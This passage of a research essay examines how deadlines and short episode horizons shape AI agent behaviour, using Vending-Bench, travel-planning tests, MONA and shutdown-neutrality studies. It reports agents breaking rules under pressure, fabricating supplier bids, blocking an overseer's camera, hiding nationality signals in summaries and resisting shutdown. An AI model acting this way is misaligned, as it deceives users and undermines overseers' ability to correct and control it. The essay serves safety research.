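| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable models trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop in rule-following and also succeeded less often.

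High pressure combined deadlines with urgent language and blocked options, so these numbers don't measure the effect of time alone. In one example, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. After trying every train, the agent booked a flight and called it an exception. Without the urgent language, an agent under the same constraints refused and explained that no permitted route existed. This suggests that the urgent language mattered, since neither agent could meet the deadline within the rules.

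The researchers also tried hiding the urgent messages and tool failures from the part of the agent that makes plans. Under high pressure, this raised rule-keeping from 46.8% to 55.8% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% in GPT-4o. In both models, rule-keeping stayed well below its low-pressure level.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning task to more than 50 steps, with no corrective feedback and no added deadline pressure, and agents satisfied fewer of the task's constraints. Late violations can therefore come from the length of the run alone, so a test needs to compare behavior at the same step under different limits.

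### A vending machine business with one year to run

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, is a longer and more realistic test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. In the original version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages or when the model could no longer pay the fee, so different models reached different simulated dates.

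The original score was the final net worth, which included unsold stock at its purchase price. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and counts only the money balance at the end. Ignoring unsold stock creates a deadline effect like the one in the fishery example. If a crate of drinks costs $100 and won't sell before the year ends, buying it leaves the original score unchanged but lowers the new one by $100. A good agent should therefore stop restocking in time to sell what it has, even though this would harm a business that stays open.

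The same scoring also penalizes some misconduct less near the end. An agent that ignores a refund request keeps the money, and late in the simulation the customer has less time to complain or shop elsewhere. Breaking an agreement with a supplier on the last day does not lower the agent's score if the simulation stops before the supplier can respond. BusinessDay reports that the agent's instructions are to maximize its balance after one year, so the agent has been told when the end will come.

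Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behavior by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the vending test. It describes Opus 4.8 as an improvement and Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored customer complaints.

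However, these comparisons are between models, so they don't establish whether misconduct rises toward the end of the year or whether moving the end date would change it. Answering those questions would require counting violations by simulated date and running the simulation with different end dates.

That experiment is worth doing because, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, when this model declined to act unethically, it seemed to do so out of fear of bad consequences rather than ethics. For example, it refused to fix prices with a competitor because doing so was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had instead appealed to honesty and integrity. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if fear of punishment restrains it, the restraint should weaken as the time left for punishment runs out. A model that follows a principle should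 behave the same way on the last day as on the first.

In one run of the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to a deadline that existed only in its reasoning. It tried to stock products before they had arrived and wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It sent emails warning that less than 24 hours remained, announced that the business was closing, and later tried to contact the FBI. As with context anxiety, the mistaken deadline affected the model's behavior more than the real one.

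A decline late in a run can have causes other than the approaching end. Backlund and Petersson found that all the models they tested used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, although the runs had no fixed final date. They also found no clear link between failures and when the context window filled up. In a one-year test, a similar decline could be mistaken for end-of-episode behavior unless some runs lasted longer.

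### A test protocol

Because a language-model agent's history is mostly text, a researcher can easily save a run, make several copies and change only the stated limit. This is a useful control, but the simulated environment has to be saved at the same point. The control is harder to apply to a robot in the real world, which can't return to exactly the same situation.

1. Save a run at step 40 of a 50-step task. Continue some copies with a limit of 45 steps, some with a limit of 100, and some with no stated limit. Change every earlier mention of the limit to match, including countdowns and dates in tool results. All the copies have done the same work, so a consistent difference over the next five steps comes from the limit. Repeat this from step 5 with the same number of steps left, to compare late behavior with early behavior.
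2. Show some copies a false clock. Tell one group that 5 steps remain when 60 do, and another that 60 remain when only 5 do. This separates the displayed time from the real effects of running short, such as a nearly full context window. In a separate copy, ask the model how much time it thinks is left, since a model that misreads the clock can't give a valid result.
3. As with the hopper, let some runs continue past the limit. Look for costs that the score missed, such as unpaid bills, unanswered complaints or software that no longer works. In a vending test, a simple fixed program could run the business for another 60 days and record what happens to the balance.
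4. Count violations by the number of steps left, and divide by the number of chances the agent had to commit one. Count empty and unreadable answers separately.

In at least one version of the test, the model should be able to complete the task by permitted means. Otherwise, the result will mix the effect of the deadline with the effect of being stuck. The following patterns help distinguish these causes.

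| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Violations rise as the stated end approaches, at any step number | The deadline |
| Violations rise with the step number, whatever the stated limit | The length of the run |
| Violations rise only when the permitted route fails | The blocked task |
| The rise disappears without the invalid answers | A recording error |

The copies need to come from many different saved runs, because one unusual history could affect all its copies in the same way. The test also needs enough runs to detect a realistic change. If 5% of runs contain a violation with a distant limit and 15% do with a close one, a researcher needs about 140 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with five runs per model, the number used for each Vending-Bench 2 score, would usually miss a difference of this size.

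## Judging the harm to expect from short-horizon agents

An agent that counts only the reward of one episode gains nothing from money, computing power or influence that would benefit it only after the episode ends. Some researchers therefore regard a short horizon as a safety feature. But such an agent also ignores any damage that occurs after the episode, so a short horizon makes some kinds of harm less likely and others more likely.

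### Why some researchers want short horizons

A common worry is that advanced agents would seek power and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. How much they help depends on the time left. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and can give up five steps of reward to gain resources that double its reward from then on. With n steps left and no discounting, it earns 2(n − 5) points if it gathers the resources and n if it doesn't, so gathering them earns more only when more than ten steps remain. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 190 points with the resources and 100 without, so gathering them is always better.

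*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies this idea to a theoretical design for a very capable agent. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets 0 for any steps that remain. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the last reward has been set, so gaining power outside the room can't raise the reward the agent is maximizing.

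The sealed room isn't enough by itself, because the agent has to learn where its reward comes from. It might conclude that the reward is whatever number the computer stores, and trick the operator into having that number changed after the episode. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode. They assume that tracking the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone. If so, the probability that the agent eventually drops all models that track the outside world approaches 1 as the penalty gets stricter. The guarantee covers only the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run in practice.

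Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single step and add rewards for actions that look likely to be useful later. In one of their gridworlds, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point, and a camera then ends the episode. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole and earn 2 points, minus 0.01 for each step. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but the single-step agent didn't, because blocking it earns no immediate reward.

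### The argument for reckless harm

The case against short horizons has four premises:

1. The agent acts to maximize the reward of the current episode.
2. Consequences after the end don't change that reward, so harm that arrives later costs the agent nothing.
3. A disaster before the end costs the agent at most the reward it could still have earned, which is very little near the end.
4. Some actions that earn a little extra reward also risk great harm.

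If all four are true, the agent will risk great harm for a small gain near the end of an episode. The hopper's final leap is a harmless version of this. How far the argument extends to more capable agents depends on how they learn, how the designer scores them and what they can do in a few steps.

### Whether the training horizon becomes the agent's goal

An agent trained on short episodes may still care about what happens after they end. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only near-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent's own aims are near-term. A language model, for example, could acquire long-term aims before any reinforcement learning, because it learns from human text and many people write about goals that lie years ahead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the training incentive to cheat over several steps,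 but that a model could still cheat because of a "character" it acquired in other training.

The possibility that a model has longer-term aims weakens both sides of the debate. Such a model may care about damage after the episode ends, but it may also have a reason to seek power.

The episode in the code may also be shorter than the period that training rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an environment with a button that earns 1 point in the current episode and costs 10 points in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses it every time, which earns 1 point in the first episode and −9 in each later one. If a developer trains many agents and keeps those with the highest total over 20 episodes, the remaining agents will be those that leave the button alone, so the selection favors agents that look beyond the episode.

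A prompt can also set a language model's horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five models $1 to start with and the choice between the silver and gold coins described earlier. All five chose the safe silver coin when they had ten rounds to play. Gold is the better choice with three rounds, and the three reasoning models chose it when the prompt let them reason for as long as they needed, but chose silver when told to keep their reasoning short.

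The prompt told the models to maximize their expected returns, so the test shows that they can work out when a short horizon favors a gamble, but not that they would gamble without that instruction. The researchers present it as an informal check. Models also differ in how they respond to a known ending, as the last-round results in the previous section show.

### Harm that arrives after the end

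Harm that occurs after an episode ends can still lower the agent's score. A grade on the final state can count damage that is already visible, such as a broken robot or an unpaid bill, but it misses damage that develops later unless the grader can predict it.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes this gap in the training of chatbots. The usual methods rely on judgments of single responses, so they overlook delayed effects and effects that build up over many conversations. For example, each flattering answer may please a user, even if a year of flattery worsens their judgment.

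An agent that ignores later harm still needs a reason to cause it. Usually the harm would be a side effect of an action that earns reward, but an agent could also threaten harm to get reward. Cohen and colleagues consider whether their boxed agent might demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the box. Since the agent doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards.

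They don't consider this extremely dangerous, because the agent can act outside the room only through the operator. If the operator does nothing after leaving, the threat is empty. But this reply depends on the room being sealed. An agent with internet access could start a program that keeps running after the episode, and the operator couldn't stop it by doing nothing.

### The limit on what the agent can lose

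Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this limit with an assistant that keeps a running total of a user's satisfaction and has to stop if the total reaches zero. Suppose the total is 10 points and the assistant has time for one more answer.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 point for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
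| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent can lose only the 10 points it has, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. It chooses the very detailed answer, which has the worst possible result.

If the scoring rule let the total fall below zero, the agent would give the moderate answer instead, even with only one answer left.

Even a long horizon doesn't always prevent harm. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a future worth 100 points. If a disaster would end that future but immediately bring 101 points, the agent maximizes its discounted reward by causing the disaster, however much other people lose. Lengthening the horizon makes an agent protect its own future reward, which protects other people only when their losses also reduce that reward.

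### What a reckless plan can gain

A short horizon also limits how much the agent can gain by causing harm. If it can earn at most 3 points per step and has five steps left, no plan can earn more than 15 points, and a plan that takes six steps to produce any reward earns nothing. This rules out schemes that need long preparation, but not harm that takes a single step, which can be far larger than the agent's gain. For example, an agent that needs disk space to finish its task could delete a company's backups with one command.

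The harm to expect depends mostly on what the agent can do in a few steps. A simulated hopper can only fall over, while an agent that can transfer money or delete data could do serious damage with its last action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to cause unacceptable harm. They warn that this may be a tight constraint for a very capable agent, and nobody knows in advance how small the steps would have to be.

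### The trade-off between carelessness and self-continuation

Making an agent count later rewards makes it more careful, but also gives it a reason to gather resources and stay in operation. Partial-episode bootstrapping does this by counting reward after the training cut-off. The table covers an agent that earns 1 point per step and has one of three options: taking the risky shortcut from the earlier example, gathering the resources that double its reward, or giving up 5 points to block a shutdown that would otherwise happen now.

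| What the agent counts | Takes the shortcut | Gathers resources | Blocks the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward up to the time limit, γ = 1 | In the last 7 steps | With more than 10 steps left | With more than 5 steps left |
| All future reward, γ = 0.99, shutdown recorded as a termination | Never | Always | Always |
| All future reward, γ = 0.99, shutdown recorded as a truncation | Never | Always | Never |

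Showing an agent how much time remains keeps its horizon short and lets it choose when to take risks, but it also lets an overseer predict when the risky period will come.

As the first row shows, even an agent with a time limit can have a reason to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds shutdown requests to existing agent tasks and analyzes the reasons language-model agents give for not complying. These include prioritizing the task and doubting that the request has proper authority. Neither reason requires a goal beyond the current episode.

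Recording shutdowns as truncations removes the agent's incentive to resist them, but the agent then plans as if a shutdown would never interrupt its work. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) criticizes two earlier proposals with a similar effect because the resulting agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. These agents also make long-term investments even when shutdown will probably come before the investments pay off.

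### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley's own proposal is to let the agent plan far ahead but train it to prefer one run over another only when both are the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as though it can't change the probability of shutdown at any step. It can still invest for later, but it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

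Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way in gridworlds that contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 points without the button or a coin worth 4 points with it. The reward is scaled so that the best run of each length earns the same. The agent plays each gridworld 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts, and the software multiplies the reward by

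0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where i is the number of the attempt, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose the agent has pressed the button on both of its first two attempts. On the third, it gets 90% of the usual reward if it presses the button again and 111% if it doesn't. Because it can't remember its choices, its best policy is to press the button half the time and collect the best coin it can reach in each case.

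Agents trained with PPO and A2C scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on gridworlds they hadn't seen in training. A score of 1 means choosing each episode length half the time. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.96 on similar problems written as text. The PPO and A2C agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coin value available for their chosen length than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

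This score can hide a drop in the number of points an agent collects, because it measures performance relative to the chosen length, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also notes. In the example above, a perfectly neutral agent collects 3 points on average and an agent that always presses the button collects 4, but both get the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues accept this because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

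An agent that is neutral about shutdown can be reckless, because the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time, and working does so 1% of the time. An agent that maximizes the expected total should work, because working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not a shutdown follows.

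Thornley replies that every method short of full alignment will sometimes produce choices people dislike, and that this agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to value stolen money less, so that it chooses to work instead. This is a good reply for harm that people notice and can repair, but it doesn't help if nobody detects the theft or if the agent's first mistake is irreversible.

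The agent can still take care to avoid accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, and a robot hit by a car has not received it. In his example, a robot that crosses a busy road has a 50% chance of earning 4 points and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 2. Waiting for the road to clear earns 3 points, so the neutral robot waits.

### Human approval in place of the missing future

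An overseer can supply the foresight that a short-horizon agent lacks. In MONA, the reward for each action is its immediate result plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent maximizes this total one step at a time, so training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its code often failed a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA and the same rewards for each step, the model scored lower during training but wrote better code.

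In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass on the nationality through its choice of words. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

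The hidden signals returned when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. They had a frozen model make the loan decision and scored the summary by the result. The model in training learned to influence the frozen one. For MONA to work, approval has to reflect how good a plan looks in advance, without using the outcome.

Relying on an overseer's approval rules out good plans that look like mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before it proved brilliant. Approval also fails if the overseer mistakenly approves a single harmful action, and the agent has an incentive to make its actions look good. The researchers developed MONA for models much more capable than those of 2025. They didn't recommend it for the 2025 models, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

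### Comparing the remedies

The remedies address different parts of the argument, so a designer may need more than one.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random endings | There is no last moment to exploit if the chance of stopping is constant | Later harm still costs nothing, and a high chance of stopping makes the agent careless throughout |
| Scoring after the end | Damage that appears during the extra period counts | Harm after that period, and a reason to manipulate the later score |
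| Explicit harm penalties | Specified harm is costly even at the last step | Harm that nobody specifies or detects, and losses larger than the agent can bear |
| Approval of each step | The agent gets guidance about the future without a long horizon of its own | Harm the overseer doesn't foresee, and the loss of good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| Outside limits on late actions | The agent can't take the blocked actions, whatever its goals | Harm from permitted actions, and risks moved to earlier steps |

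Scoring an agent on what happens after it stops brings back part of the trade-off. If the score covers the next 60 days, the agent has a reason to influence them. Letting a fixed program run the business during that period doesn't fully solve this, because a model in the loan experiment learned to steer a frozen successor. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* nevertheless argues for measures that follow people over days, months and years, and for stating whose welfare those measures cover.

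A harm penalty has to be large to deter an action that rarely causes a disaster. Suppose an action at the last step earns 1 extra point and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The penalty must exceed 100 points to make the action unattractive, or 1,000 points if the software detects only one disaster in ten.

A designer who can't list every kind of harm can penalize an agent's overall impact instead. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes such a penalty in a formal model of an assistant and a human. It proves that any policy that sometimes has more impact than necessary, as measured by the penalty, is worse than one that never does. The designer still has to find a measure that captures the harm people care about.

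Limits set outside the agent work even if its goals are wrong. A company might require a person's approval for large payments, or withdraw an agent's permission to delete files before the agent's session ends. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies a theoretical agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that pursuing its goal looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given simple type of event before a mentor has done so. Researchers still need to develop practical versions of this agent.

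A limit that covers only the final steps can move the risk to earlier steps instead of removing it. If the software blocks the shortcut in the last seven steps, the agent has only 7 points left to lose when the block begins, so it takes the shortcut in the three steps before that. The block still lowers its chance of crashing from 52% to 27%. Blocking the last 11 steps removes the incentive to take the shortcut. For irreversible actions, applying the limit throughout the episode is safer.
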